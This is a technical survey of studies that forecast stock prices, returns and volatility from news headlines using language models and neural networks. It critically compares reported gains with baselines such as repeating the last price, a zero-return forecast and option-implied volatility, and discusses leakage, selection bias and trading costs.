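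Akusta's measure of how much each input matters gives another reason to doubt that TextBlob caused the 37% drop in error. In the whole-period network with TextBlob, the closing price scores 595 and TextBlob only 6.6, so the network hardly uses TextBlob. Random variation between training runs could have caused the drop instead.

*News Sentiment Embeddings for Stock Price Forecasting* reports the largest improvement, with headlines improving forecasts of the S&P 500 fund SPY by at least 40%. If the version without headlines were as good as persistence, a 40% lower RMSE would require a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual next-day returns. The text input was one headline a day, picked at random when there were several, and the best model represented it with four numbers.

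The study trained 390 models, and its search for the best one favoured headlines because it tried about eleven versions with headlines and only one without for each network and type of price data. The best of eleven versions will usually beat a single version even if the headlines are worthless, particularly when the study ranks the models by their test error. The best model's $R^2$ on price levels was 0.993. If SPY's price had a standard deviation of about 30 dollars over the test years, 2016 to 2019, and typically moved by 2 dollars a day, persistence would have had an $R^2$ of about 0.996.

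Other recent ablations report gains of the same order. *Stock Market Prediction Using Node Transformer Architecture Integrated with BERT Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that adding social media sentiment lowers the MAPE by 10%. *Multimodal Stock Price Prediction* (2025), on Russian shares, reports that news lowers the MAPE by 55%, from 0.397 to 0.256. The reduction is actually 36%, because 55% is how much higher the error is without news than with it.

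### Replacing the news instead of removing it

Removing the headlines leaves a trained network with fewer inputs and fewer weights to fit, while a prompted model gets a shorter prompt and may answer more cautiously. Any of these changes can affect the error, even if the headlines contain nothing useful about the stock.

A stricter test keeps the news but gives each stock another company's headlines. If the content matters, the forecasts should get worse. Wang ran this test on language models that traded stocks. Each day, Wang randomly swapped the headlines among the companies in the news and inserted the receiving company's alias. The models had given news as the reason for 29% of their decisions, but the headlines did not improve their decisions. With the wrong headlines, the models' total return differed by 2.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −5.3 to +1.1, and removing the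 news altogether did not make them worse either.

Among the price studies, PriceSeer's fake articles come closest to the control of exchanging headlines between stocks, but they still concern the right company and keep part of the original story. Exchanging headlines would take little extra work for any study that already has a model and a set of articles. The study would still need to compare its forecasts with the last close, because a model can use the right company's news and still forecast the price less accurately than repeating the last close would.

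## Forecasts compared with repeating the last price

Few studies of closing prices report the error of the persistence forecast, which repeats the last price, although it takes only one line of code. Where researchers have measured this error, it has usually been slightly lower than the language model's.

Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis (2019), in *High-performance stock index trading*, trained an LSTM on past prices of US stock indices and tested it from January 2010 to May 2018. On the S&P 500, its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) was 0.66%, compared with 0.64% for repeating the last close. They made the same comparison for a two-LSTM model that Baek and Kim had published in 2018 with a MAPE of 1.08%. Repeating the last close over the same test period gave 0.83%, so that model's error was about 30% larger.

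Only the percentage errors in this comparison are usable. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis also list an MAE of 20.02 points for persistence and 11.07 for the LSTM, but these correspond to different index levels, so the gap doesn't show that the LSTM is more accurate. Dividing each MAE by its MAPE gives an index level of about 3,100 for persistence and 1,700 for the LSTM. The persistence figures probably come from a version of the index that reinvests dividends.

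More recently, Sitaula and Opitz measured the error of persistence on the S&P 500 from 2021 to 2025, and Tan and colleagues measured it on 30 large US-listed stocks and ten commodities. The table compares each persistence error with the error of the most accurate model in the same test.

| Test | Persistence MAPE | Best model's MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, next day, 2010–2018 | 0.64% | 0.66% |
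| S&P 500, next day, 2021–2025 | 0.82% | 0.84% |
| 30 large stocks, 3 days ahead | 2.54% | 2.61% |
| 30 large stocks, 7 days ahead | 3.62% | 3.75% |
| 10 commodities, 3 days ahead | 2.54% | 2.62% |
| 10 commodities, 7 days ahead | 3.24% | 3.29% |

A forecast with a larger error than persistence can still be useful if it predicts the direction of price changes. Chalvatzis and Hristu-Varsakelis illustrate this with a price that goes from 101 to 100, then 98, then 101. Forecasts of 95, 92 and 105 get every direction right but have an MAE of 5, while forecasts of 102, 101 and 97 get every direction wrong and have an MAE of 3. Persistence predicts no direction but has the lowest MAE, 2.

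Their own network, however, had no hidden skill at predicting direction. It got the direction of the S&P 500 right on 51.05% of days, fewer than expected by chance given how often it predicted rises and how often the index rose.

### Twenty years of S&P 500 closes

Sitaula and Opitz ran the most thorough comparison with repeating the last price. They collected S&P 500 data from January 2006 to July 2025, trained their models on the first 80% of days and tested them on the last 966. Each model received nine inputs: the last close, the VIX volatility index, the dollar's exchange rate, the federal funds rate, unemployment, consumer sentiment and three indicators calculated from past prices. The inputs included no news, so the results show how hard it is to beat repeating the last price but not whether headlines would help.

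The study tested five kinds of linear regression and 24 neural network configurations. Half of the configurations were LSTMs and half were plain recurrent networks, which also process a sequence step by step but have no separate memory. The study trained each configuration 30 times from different random starting weights, giving 720 networks. The table shows the best model from each family. Lasso is a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero.

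| Model | Average RMSE (index points) | Standard deviation across runs | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 | – | 0.817% |
| Recurrent network, three layers | 53.97 | 0.31 | 0.837% |
| LSTM, one layer | 54.06 | 0.56 | 0.843% |
| LSTM, two layers | 54.41 | 0.50 | 0.847% |
| Lasso regression | 54.63 | – | 0.864% |
| Recurrent network, one layer | 56.27 | 0.83 | 0.881% |

No configuration had a lower average RMSE than persistence. The comparison slightly favours the networks, because the table shows the best of several configurations, chosen by their error on the test days. One passage in the paper gives the three-layer network's RMSE as 54.62 instead of 53.97, but both figures are above persistence's 53.16.

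The lasso regression's MSE is about 5.6% higher than that of persistence. Estimating ten coefficients from 3,840 days should add only about 0.3%, so random estimation error cannot explain most of the gap. A likelier cause is the rise in the index, from an average of roughly 2,000 points over the training years to 4,800 over the test years. If the regression multiplies the last close by 0.995 instead of 1, the forecast is about right at 2,000 points but 14 points too low at 4,800. An offset of 13 points would account for the whole gap. Researchers can avoid this problem by forecasting the return instead of the price level.

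Sitaula and Opitz also averaged the forecasts of ten networks to reduce the effect of random starting weights. The averaged forecasts had an RMSE of 53.90 for the LSTMs and 53.71 for the recurrent networks. Neither differed significantly in accuracy from repeating the last price (Diebold-Mariano p = 0.178 and 0.250), but the test has little power over 966 days.

These tests compare accuracy, so the forecasts could still contain some signal. Sitaula and Opitz could have tested for it with the Clark-West adjustment or the correlation between predicted and actual changes, but they report neither.

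### How an RMSE of 55 becomes 34

Published studies of the same task often report much lower errors. Sitaula and Opitz attribute this to three practices: smoothing the prices used to grade the forecasts, leaving out the persistence forecast, and reporting only the best of several training runs. They estimate that a paper could report an RMSE of about 34 points for a model whose true RMSE is about 55.

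Smoothing has the largest effect. Some researchers apply wavelet denoising, which splits a price series into slow and fast movements and removes the small fast ones. This can be reasonable for training data. But if they also smooth the test prices, the model no longer has to predict the actual close, and Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this lowers its RMSE by 10 to 20 points.

A simpler form of smoothing shows why. Suppose a researcher replaces each close with the average of that close and the ones before and after it. If prices follow a random walk with daily steps of standard deviation $\sigma$, the error from repeating today's real close as the forecast of tomorrow's smoothed price is

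$$\frac{P_t + P_{t+1} + P_{t+2}}{3} - P_t = \frac{2\varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2}}{3}$$

When only the target is smoothed, the persistence error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}/3$, or 0.745, times $\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 53.16 points, the RMSE of persistence falls to 39.6 without any improvement in the forecast. If the researcher smooths the inputs as well and repeats today's smoothed price, it falls to 30.7. Part of that drop comes from leaked information, because today's smoothed price already gives tomorrow's close a weight of one third.

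They estimate that reporting only the best run lowers the RMSE by another 1 to 3 points. This agrees with the spread they measured. The standard deviation across runs was between 0.3 and 1.7 points for most configurations, and the lowest of 30 normally distributed results is on average about two standard deviations below the mean. One of the 180 single-layer recurrent networks reached an RMSE of 52.99, slightly below that of repeating the last price. By the formula that links MSE to correlation, a forecast with that RMSE would need a correlation of at least 0.08 with the next day's change. Such a correlation would be a valuable signal, but this result was the best of 180 attempts and came from luck.

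Persistence has an RMSE of 53.16, so an RMSE of 34 would require the model's predicted price changes to have a correlation of about 0.77 with the actual next-day changes. Readers can't see this problem if the persistence RMSE is left out, because an error of 34 points on an index near 5,000 looks small.

The figure of 34 is an illustration, because Sitaula and Opitz give no table of runs that produced it. Their separate estimates imply a range of about 32 to 44 points for a model that starts at 55, so 34 is near the bottom.

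### Language models that receive news

LEAF, the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, includes text, which the S&P 500 study lacks. A language model searches the web for events that might affect each stock, such as earnings, analysts' ratings or news about competitors. Two other models then check each event, and LEAF keeps it only if both judge it real and agree on when it became public. When 47 specialists audited 500 examples from all of LEAF's subjects, they found information from after the stated date in eight, none of which concerned a stock, compared with 43 before the checks.

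In the price test, each model received 14 days of prices, with or without the events, and forecast closing prices for the next three or seven trading days. The table gives the results for stocks.

| Forecast | MAPE, 3 days, prices only | With events | MAPE, 7 days, prices only | With events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last price | 2.539% | – | 3.619% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.711% | 2.606% | 3.819% | 3.751% |
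| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.691% | 2.640% | 3.813% | 3.768% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.679% | 2.646% | 3.787% | 3.796% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.970% | 2.698% | 4.159% | 3.903% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.748% | 2.873% | 3.865% | 4.028% |

Including events lowered the three-day error by between 1% and 9% for four of the five language models and raised it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the five was as accurate as repeating the last price. TimesFM and Chronos-2, two networks trained on many kinds of numerical series, were also less accurate than the last price, and so was every model on commodities. Without the last-price row, the table would make news look useful in most cases.

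Tan and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the price errors and did not test next-day prices. They also put the models at a disadvantage by instructing them not to "lazily repeat the last closing price" and to produce a path that changes from day to day. They did this because a model could otherwise match the baseline by copying it. But if a model detects no signal, it should repeat the last price, since any other forecast adds error.

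At three days, Claude Sonnet 5 with events has a 2.6% larger error than persistence. Assuming normally distributed returns, forecast deviations from the last price that are uncorrelated with the actual price moves would produce this gap if they were typically 23% as large as those moves. Deviations with a correlation of 0.05 would produce it if they were typically 29% as large. The price errors are therefore consistent with both a model that has no signal and one that exaggerates a realistic signal.

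Tan and colleagues call exact price forecasting inherently infeasible. However, their results with this prompt are consistent with both an efficient market and one with a small predictive signal.

### Does the text help with direction?

In a separate test, Tan and colleagues asked 16 models whether each of the 30 stocks would rise by more than 0.5%, fall by more than 0.5%, or do neither over the next one or two trading days. Each accuracy in the table has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.5 percentage points.

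| Model | Accuracy, 1 day, prices only | With events | Accuracy, 2 days, prices only | With events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.7% | 44.1% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.7% | 40.9% | 42.3% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.1% | 39.0% | 43.3% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.7% | 38.9% | 44.0% | 45.7% |
| Average of all 16 models | 36.0% | 39.7% | 38.2% | 41.9% |

Events raised the accuracy of 14 models at one day and 15 at two days. The average gain was 3.7 percentage points at one day and 3.6 at two. Tan and colleagues conclude that market trends are partly predictable from text. They compare some results with random guessing among three answers, which would be right 33.3% of the time.

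A better baseline is to always answer "down." By the paper's count, large stocks fell by more than 0.5% in 41.8% of cases, rose by more than 0.5% in 40.2%, and stayed in between in 18.1%. If those proportions hold for this test, the baseline would be right about 42% of the time. With events, only one of the 16 models beat that at the one-day horizon, and ten did at the two-day horizon.

These shares also suggest how text could raise accuracy without helping a model predict direction. "Neutral" is right only 18% of the time, while a random choice between up and down is right about 41% of the time. A model with no directional skill that answers "neutral" in 22% of cases would score about 36%. If adding news led it to answer "neutral" in only 6% of cases, it would score about 40%, an increase equal to the whole average gain at the one-day horizon.

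In LEAF's results on smaller companies, models answered "neutral" less often when they had events as well as prices. Tan and colleagues asked for longer-term forecasts in five categories, and Gemini 3.1 Flash answered "neutral" in 84% of cases with prices alone and in 38% with events added. The three other models they list shifted in the same direction, but by less. Reporting how often a model is right when it answers "up" or "down" would distinguish forecasting skill from a tendency to answer "neutral" less often.

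The strongest evidence for a signal comes from the models' confidence ratings. Tan and colleagues had two models rate each stock's predictability on a five-point scale. With events, Gemini 3.1 Pro's one-day accuracy rose from 35.3% for the stocks it rated least predictable to 52.2% for those it rated most predictable. Without events, its ratings had no such relationship with accuracy. This shows that the model can use text to identify cases where its answers are more often right, but it may be identifying stocks that will move without being able to predict the direction. Stocks with important news move more, so they rarely end up in the neutral category, and a random guess between up and down would then be right almost half the time.

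LEAF dates events by calendar day and lets the model use events through the day of the last close. The model's input may therefore include news published after that close, and the model may get credit for the overnight price reaction. This matters most for one-day forecasts.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow, because they treat all 1,410 forecasts (47 for each of 30 stocks) as independent, when stocks move together. If whether a forecast is correct has an average correlation of 0.1 between stocks on the same day, the margin of error for each accuracy figure roughly doubles, to about 5 percentage points. The estimated difference in accuracy between the two versions of a model is somewhat more precise, because both forecast the same stocks on the same days.

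LEAF also includes a test in which accuracy rises steadily with the share of events whose sentiment matches the stock's later move. This shows that the models respond to the text, but it is not evidence of forecasting ability, because Tan and colleagues selected those events after looking at the outcome.

The price and direction results do not contradict each other, because the two tests used different comparisons. Tan and colleagues compared each model with the last price in the price test, but mainly with the same model without text in the direction test. News can improve a model and still leave it less accurate than a simple rule such as repeating the last price. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference to slow reactions to complex news, which could make a trend predictable even if exact prices are not. Slow reactions are possible, but the different comparisons could explain the results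 without them.

### Returns compared with a forecast of zero

For studies of returns, the equivalent of repeating the last price is forecasting a return of zero. In a study first posted in November 2025, Rahimikia and colleagues used this baseline to test time-series foundation models on US stocks from 2001 to 2023. Developers train these models on large collections of numerical series, much as they train language models on text, and offer them as general-purpose forecasters. The models predicted each stock's next-day return above the interest rate from past returns alone.

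The table compares two versions of Amazon's foundation model Chronos with CatBoost, which is built from decision trees. The Sharpe ratios, calculated before trading costs, are for portfolios that buy the top tenth of stocks by forecast and short the bottom tenth.

| Model | Out-of-sample $R^2$, 5 days of past returns | 252 days | 512 days | Sharpe ratio, 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos as released | −46.86% | −2.49% | −1.37% | 2.92 |
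| Chronos, further trained on stock returns | −17.02% | −1.85% | −1.89% | 0.07 at most |
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.03% | −0.03% | 6.39 |

All of these forecasts are less accurate than forecasting a return of zero. An $R^2$ of −46.86% means the model predicts large moves when almost none of the movement is predictable. If its forecasts have no correlation with returns, they must typically be about 68% as large as the returns themselves. With 512 days of history, this figure falls to about 12%. The released version may have had an unfair advantage, because its training data could overlap with the test years.

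Yet the released version of Chronos ranked stocks well enough to produce a Sharpe ratio of 2.92. Further training on stock returns improved its $R^2$ with 252 days of history but reduced its best Sharpe ratio to nearly zero. A researcher choosing between the two versions by squared error would therefore have picked the further-trained one, despite its much lower Sharpe ratio.

Rahimikia and colleagues also trained Chronos from scratch on financial returns alone. With 512 days of history, this version got the direction right 51.36% of the time and had a Sharpe ratio of 5.42. It was still less accurate than a forecast of zero.

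These Sharpe ratios would be hard to achieve in real trading. The portfolios change every day and weight small and large companies equally, although small companies' shares cost more to trade. At a trading cost of 0.2%, only some of the models kept a positive Sharpe ratio. The study also does not show whether headlines would add to the signal in past returns.

### Headlines compared with option prices

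Forecasts of risk also have a natural benchmark, the volatility implied by option prices. An option's price depends on how much traders expect the underlying asset to move, so it implies a forecast of volatility. The VIX index summarises this forecast for the S&P 500 and the VXN for the NASDAQ-100. Like a closing price, both indices should already reflect public news.

In *Calibration-Induced Degeneracy in LLM Financial Forecasting*, posted in August 2026, a language model read up to 25 headlines a day and rated their importance for US stocks from 0 to 100. The plan was to test whether this score improved forecasts of the next day's risk for SPY and QQQ, funds that track the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq-100. Risk meant either the squared return or the chance of an unusually large move, so the test did not cover whether prices would rise or fall.

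The forecast of the variance, the expected squared return, was

$$h_t = q_t\, e^{\,c + d z_t}$$

where $q_t$ is the variance implied by option prices, $z_t$ is the rescaled importance score, and $c$ and $d$ are fitted to data from 2022. The researcher required $d$ to be zero or positive, on the assumption that important news would not reduce the next day's risk. A similar formula covered large moves, which gave four news weights across the two funds.

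All four fitted weights were zero, so the forecasts were identical with and without the score. The 856 daily scores from January 2023 to June 2026, which the researcher had paid for before fitting the weights, could not affect the result. The planned test therefore provides no evidence about whether the headlines contained a signal in those years.

In a follow-up that allowed negative weights, the score made all four forecasts slightly worse, but none of the changes was significant after correcting for four comparisons. In a second follow-up, a simple count of relevant headlines significantly improved the variance forecast for SPY but significantly worsened two of the other three forecasts. The researcher designed both follow-ups after seeing the main result, so they are weaker evidence than a planned test.

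The score carried some information about the size of SPY's next move, with a rank correlation of 0.14. This fell to 0.06 when the researcher controlled for VIX, so option prices already reflected most of what the score captured. Even the lower correlation may be inflated, because the headlines given to the language model were dated and its training data may have included what happened next.

Without option prices, the language model's headline score significantly improved forecasts of large moves in SPY. But those forecasts had an average loss of 0.328, worse than the 0.179 for forecasts based on VIX alone. Without VIX as a benchmark, the study could have reported that a language model predicts market risk from headlines.

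## Studies that predict returns from headlines

Finance researchers usually have a language model score each headline as good or bad for the stock, rather than predict a price. They then rank the day's stocks by score and check whether the high-ranked stocks later earn more than the low-ranked ones. Repeating the last closing price does not help a model do well on this test.

Researchers were predicting returns from news text before large language models existed. Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, measured the pessimism of a daily Wall Street Journal column and found that high pessimism predicted falling prices, followed by a recovery. The recovery suggests that the column reflected or shaped investors' mood rather than adding new information about companies. Ke, Kelly and Xiu (2019), in *Predicting Returns with Text Data*, predicted returns for individual companies,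 using past returns to learn which words signal good or bad news.

### From a headline score to a portfolio

One way to test a ranking is a regression of each stock's return on its score:

$$r_{i,t} = a_i + b_t + \gamma x_{i,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $x_{i,t}$ is the score of stock $i$ on day $t$. The term $a_i$ accounts for the stock's average return, and $b_t$ for movements common to all stocks that day. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the extra return associated with a one-point higher score.

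The other way is a long-short portfolio, which buys the stocks with the best scores and sells short those with the worst. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and buys them back later, so the position gains when the price falls. The table shows one day for an invented portfolio.

| Stock | Headline | Return | Profit on the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | +0.60% | +0.60% |
| B | good | −0.20% | −0.20% |
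| C | bad | −0.50% | +0.50% |
| D | bad | +0.20% | −0.20% |

The two purchases earn 0.20% on average and the two short sales 0.15%, for a total of 0.35%, or 35 basis points. If every stock had risen by a further 1 percentage point, the extra gain on the purchases would have offset the loss on the short sales, and the total would have been the same.

For daily long-short returns, the annual Sharpe ratio is

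$$S = \frac{\text{average daily return}}{\text{standard deviation of daily returns}} \times \sqrt{252}$$

Researchers often leave out the interest rate here because the short sales pay for the purchases. Multiplying $S$ by the square root of the number of years gives roughly the t-statistic of the average return.

### GPT-4 on headlines from after its training cutoff

The October 2025 version of Lopez-Lira and Tang's study covers 4,123 US stocks and 159,137 headlines from October 2021 to May 2024. The study uses a version of GPT-4 whose training data end in September 2021. About two thirds of the headlines are press releases, and the sample leaves out stories that repeat an event from the previous 90 days.

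For overnight news, the first reaction is the return from the previous close to the next open. A trader who waits for the headline can't capture this return because it is too late to buy at the previous close. The drift is the return from that open to the close of the same day, which is available to the trader. For news during trading hours, the first reaction ends 15 minutes after publication, and the drift runs from that day's close to the next day's close.

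| Long-short portfolio | Overnight news, first reaction | Overnight news, drift | Intraday news, first reaction | Intraday news, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a gain | 93.3% | 58.1% | 88.8% | 54.7% |
| Average return per day | 3.06% | 0.34% | 4.44% | 0.50% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | – | 2.97 | – | 2.63 |

About nine tenths of the move after overnight news had already happened by the time the market opened. The 93.3% therefore shows that GPT-4 usually understands what the news means for a stock, but only the remaining 34 basis points are evidence of a forecast. A Sharpe ratio of 2.97 over 670 trading days corresponds to a t-statistic of nearly 5, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

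Most of the drift followed bad news. Short sales earned 26 of the 34 basis points, and purchases earned the other 8. The portfolio earned another 19 basis points on the second day, and after that its returns were indistinguishable from zero.

Lopez-Lira and Tang also ran the test with older and smaller models. The strategy based on GPT-3.5's scores had a Sharpe ratio of 1.66, and those based on GPT-1, GPT-2 and BERT had negative ones. A data vendor's sentiment score did not help predict the drift after overnight news once the regression included GPT-4's score.

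The drift varied with the type of news. After headlines about insider share dealing, prices moved a further 26 basis points in the direction GPT-4 had indicated, and after dividend announcements they moved a further 22 basis points. After earnings reports and clinical trial results, the first reaction was more than 3%, but the drift was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### A hit rate for portfolios, not for stocks

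The 93.3% is the share of days on which the whole portfolio gained, not the share of stocks GPT-4 was right about. In the four-stock example, the day would count as a success even though half of the stocks moved the wrong way.

The 58.1% for the drift adds little information beyond the Sharpe ratio. An annual ratio of 2.97 is equivalent to a daily ratio of 0.19. If daily returns are normally distributed with a mean 0.19 standard deviations above zero, they are positive on about 57% of days.

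A rough figure for single headlines follows from the regression. The score's coefficient for the overnight drift is 0.161 percentage points, with a t-statistic of 6.80 over 129,760 headlines. Since the t-statistic of a correlation is about $\rho\sqrt{N}$, the implied correlation is

$$\rho \approx \frac{6.80}{\sqrt{129{,}760}} \approx 0.019$$

If returns are normally distributed, a correlation of this size means predicting the direction correctly 50.6% of the time. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers used wider standard errors to allow for stocks moving together. Even for the first reaction, the same calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.09.

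*News to Numbers* (2025), a master's thesis on Dow Jones articles, reports a directional accuracy of 53.4% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.08 for GPT-4. The articles date from 1989 to 2020, before GPT-4's training cutoff, so its training data may have included some of the outcomes.

### Small companies and trading costs

Most of the signal is in small companies, which Lopez-Lira and Tang define as those below the 20th percentile of company size on the New York Stock Exchange. For these companies, the drift was 98 basis points higher when GPT-4 answered YES than when it answered NO, compared with a difference of 17 basis points for the rest. The largest third of stocks did not drift after bad news.

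The portfolio also has a turnover of about 190% a day, so a cost of 10 basis points per round trip (buying and later selling) takes away 19 of the 34 basis points. The table shows the effect on the cumulative return over the whole period.

| Cost per round trip | Daily cost at 190% turnover | Cumulative return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | about 700% |
| 5 basis points | 9.5 basis points | over 300% |
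| 10 basis points | 19 basis points | over 100% |
| 20 basis points | 38 basis points | a loss |

The break-even cost is about 18 basis points, which is between Zhang and Zhang's median and mean estimates of the extra cost of trading small US stocks (about 10 and 20 basis points). Moving the portfolio only a quarter of the way to its new holdings each day slightly raised its Sharpe ratio after a 10-basis-point cost, from 1.29 to 1.34.

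These costs cover commissions and the effect of the trader's own orders on the price. They don't account for shares that short sellers cannot borrow, which matters when much of the profit comes from shorting small companies. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could profit from the drift.

### Why the Sharpe ratio fell

The Sharpe ratio for overnight news fell in every period of the sample. The standard errors below are approximate and equal one divided by the square root of the number of years.

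| Period | Sharpe ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.6 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that investors began using language models, so prices absorbed the news faster. This explanation agrees with the theory that widely known signals fade, but it only partly fits the timing. The largest fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Some funds used earlier models, but they seem unlikely to have removed so much of the signal by then.

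The differences could also be due to chance. If the true ratio had been about 3 in every period, differences at least this large would appear in roughly one sample in seven. Chance is a somewhat less convincing explanation because the ratio fell from each period to the next, but four periods are weak evidence of a trend.

The fall may also be part of a longer decline. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (He, 2026) studied headlines from 2004 to 2025 and found that predictive performance generally weakened over time, both for language models and for simple news categories. Faster trading and cheaper data could have caused this even without ChatGPT.

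Finally, a model that knew some events from shortly after its official cutoff would also do best at the start of the sample. Lopez-Lira and Tang argue against this explanation, citing GPT-4's larger advantage over GPT-3.5 later in the sample. Testing whether a model remembers the outcomes addresses this more directly.

### Text embeddings and a simpler rival

Kelly, Xiu and Chen (2024), in *Expected Returns and Large Language Models*, turn each article into an embedding rather than prompting the model to assess it. They then use a ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero, to learn which embeddings preceded high returns. The regression can pick up patterns that researchers did not think to ask about, but it needs past returns to learn from.

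They tested the method in 16 stock markets and 13 languages. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Li (2024) reports a Sharpe ratio of around 1.5 after costs of 10 basis points for large stocks and 20 for small ones, with much lower returns for large companies. Li also asks whether the profit comes in the first minute of trading, when it would be hard to capture. Lopez-Lira and Tang's results for intraday headlines are somewhat reassuring, since GPT-4's score did not significantly predict returns from one to 15 minutes after publication but did predict them from 15 minutes until the close.

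When repeating the embedding test on headlines about US companies, He added a much simpler forecasting method for comparison. A data vendor sorts headlines into 873 categories, such as analyst upgrades or insider sales. For each category, He calculated the average next-day return over the previous eight years and used it as the forecast for every new headline in that category.

| Forecast | Rank correlation with next-day return | Sharpe ratio, equal weights | Same, after costs | Sharpe ratio, weighted by company size |
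|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa embeddings | 2.41% | 4.92 | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Llama-2 embeddings | 2.67% | 4.97 | 1.24 | 1.90 |
| Category averages | 3.33% | 6.35 | 2.50 | 2.30 |
| Broad topic and ten word pairs | 2.88% | 6.36 | 2.27 | 2.04 |

The method in the last row uses 38 broad topics and a fixed list of opposites such as "raise" and "cut". It did better than either language model on all four measures. After costs, every portfolio weighted by company size lost money when it traded fully each day.

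These results strengthen the case that headlines contain a signal. A list of ten word pairs contains no record of what happened to a stock, so memorised outcomes cannot explain its success. But much of the signal is simple enough to find without a large language model. Llama-2's embeddings do add some signal, since combining them with the category averages raises the rank correlation from 3.33% to 3.54%.

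The category results may also explain why Lopez-Lira and Tang found no drift after earnings news. In He's data, stocks with negative earnings news fell a further 40 basis points on the first day, while those reporting higher earnings then lost 20 basis points over ten days. The small reversal after good news could offset the continued fall after bad news, leaving average drift near zero.

Over longer periods, a text-based ranking can predict returns for reasons unrelated to the news. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* reports that embeddings predict returns up to 18 months ahead, even after removing what known company characteristics explain. It also reports that embeddings built from news more than three years old could do much the same. Investors are unlikely to need three years to absorb a headline, so the embeddings more plausibly identify the type of company, and some types earn higher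 returns for long periods.

### How much of the move is over at publication

Kargarzadeh and colleagues, whose event-time study found that most of the price move occurred before or at publication, also looked at rumours. The gain was 0.36% on the day of the rumour and 0.01% on the day of the next report of the same type without the rumour label.

The researchers used 364,405 events with neutral news as a placebo to interpret returns after publication. Small companies with neutral news lagged their market benchmark by 0.92% over the following month, and companies with no news also lagged. Without this comparison, good news would appear to reverse and bad news to continue, because both groups were drifting down. After the researchers subtracted the placebo returns, the average drift from day 6 to day 20 was within 0.02% of zero for both good and bad news.

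Some types of news still had an effect.

| Type of news | Further move in the direction of the news, days 6–20, net of placebo |
|---|---|
| Dividends and share buybacks | +0.35% |
| Earnings | +0.22% |
| Analyst actions | +0.10% |
| Product launches | −0.18% |
| Economic news applied to a company | −0.34% |

A trading rule can appear skillful when its returns come from background drift. Betting against news of launches and partnerships at small companies earned 15.8% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. Shorting every small company in the news, regardless of the content, earned 15.9% a year with the same Sharpe ratio.

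These findings are compatible with the drift that Lopez-Lira and Tang measured. Most of the return in their study comes between the open and the close of the first trading day, which Kargarzadeh and colleagues count as part of publication day. Returns calculated from daily closing prices combine that drift with the overnight jump. A long-short portfolio also removes much of the background drift, because the background drift affects both the stocks it buys and the stocks it shorts.

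### The whole market

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT and Deepseek*, used GPT-3.5 to classify front-page headlines and alerts in the Wall Street Journal from 1996 to 2022. They then used each month's share of good news to forecast the next month's return on the US market as a whole.

From 2006 to 2022, the forecasts had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 1.17% relative to the historical average. This is higher than the best monthly result Campbell and Thompson obtained from valuation ratios with theory-based coefficients. An investor who followed the forecasts would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.51, against 0.30 for the market.

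The evidence is weaker than for individual stocks. The study has only 204 monthly forecasts, and its $R^2$ of 1.17% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11, so the expected t-statistic is about 1.5. The study reports a statistically significant result, but only the share of good news predicted returns, whereas Lopez-Lira and Tang found most of their drift after bad news. DeepSeek-R1 and BERT did not predict returns when given the same headlines.

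Chen and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's failure to its training, which put more weight on Chinese. The difference could also arise if GPT-3.5 had succeeded by chance, although they found that other prompts and GPT-4 also worked. Only 15 of the 204 months fall after GPT-3.5's training cutoff in September 2021. The researchers found no drop in performance in those months, but there are too few of them to rule one out.

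### A model trained to forecast returns

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models to forecast returns, which GPT-4 was not trained to do. The models have 8 and 30 billion parameters. They can look up past prices, technical indicators and news for S&P 500 companies, and then forecast a return over one to 126 trading days. On 396 test tasks, the trained 30B model scored 54.7, compared with 52.4 for GLM-5.3, the best commercial or open model the researchers tested.

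The score is neither an error nor a profit. If $p$ is the forecast return and $y$ the actual one, a forecast with the wrong sign scores 0, and one with the right sign scores

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(|p|,|y|)}{|p|+|y|}$$

On this measure, a forecast of +3% scores 75 when the stock gains 5%. The persistence forecast, which predicts a return of zero, always gets the worst possible score of 0, although it is very hard to beat on squared error.

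Guessing does much better. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, a forecaster that always predicts a rise of three quarters of the stock's usual move over the period gets the direction right half the time and scores about 33 on average.

The choice of tasks also makes high scores easier to reach. The researchers kept a task only if the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed, so their selection depended on the outcome. In the last test period, March to June 2026, 130 of 412 candidate tasks passed this filter. The table includes a simple momentum rule, which extends recent price trends.

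| Forecaster | 130 selected tasks | All 412 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| Momentum | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Trained 8B model | 46.5 | 25.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 |

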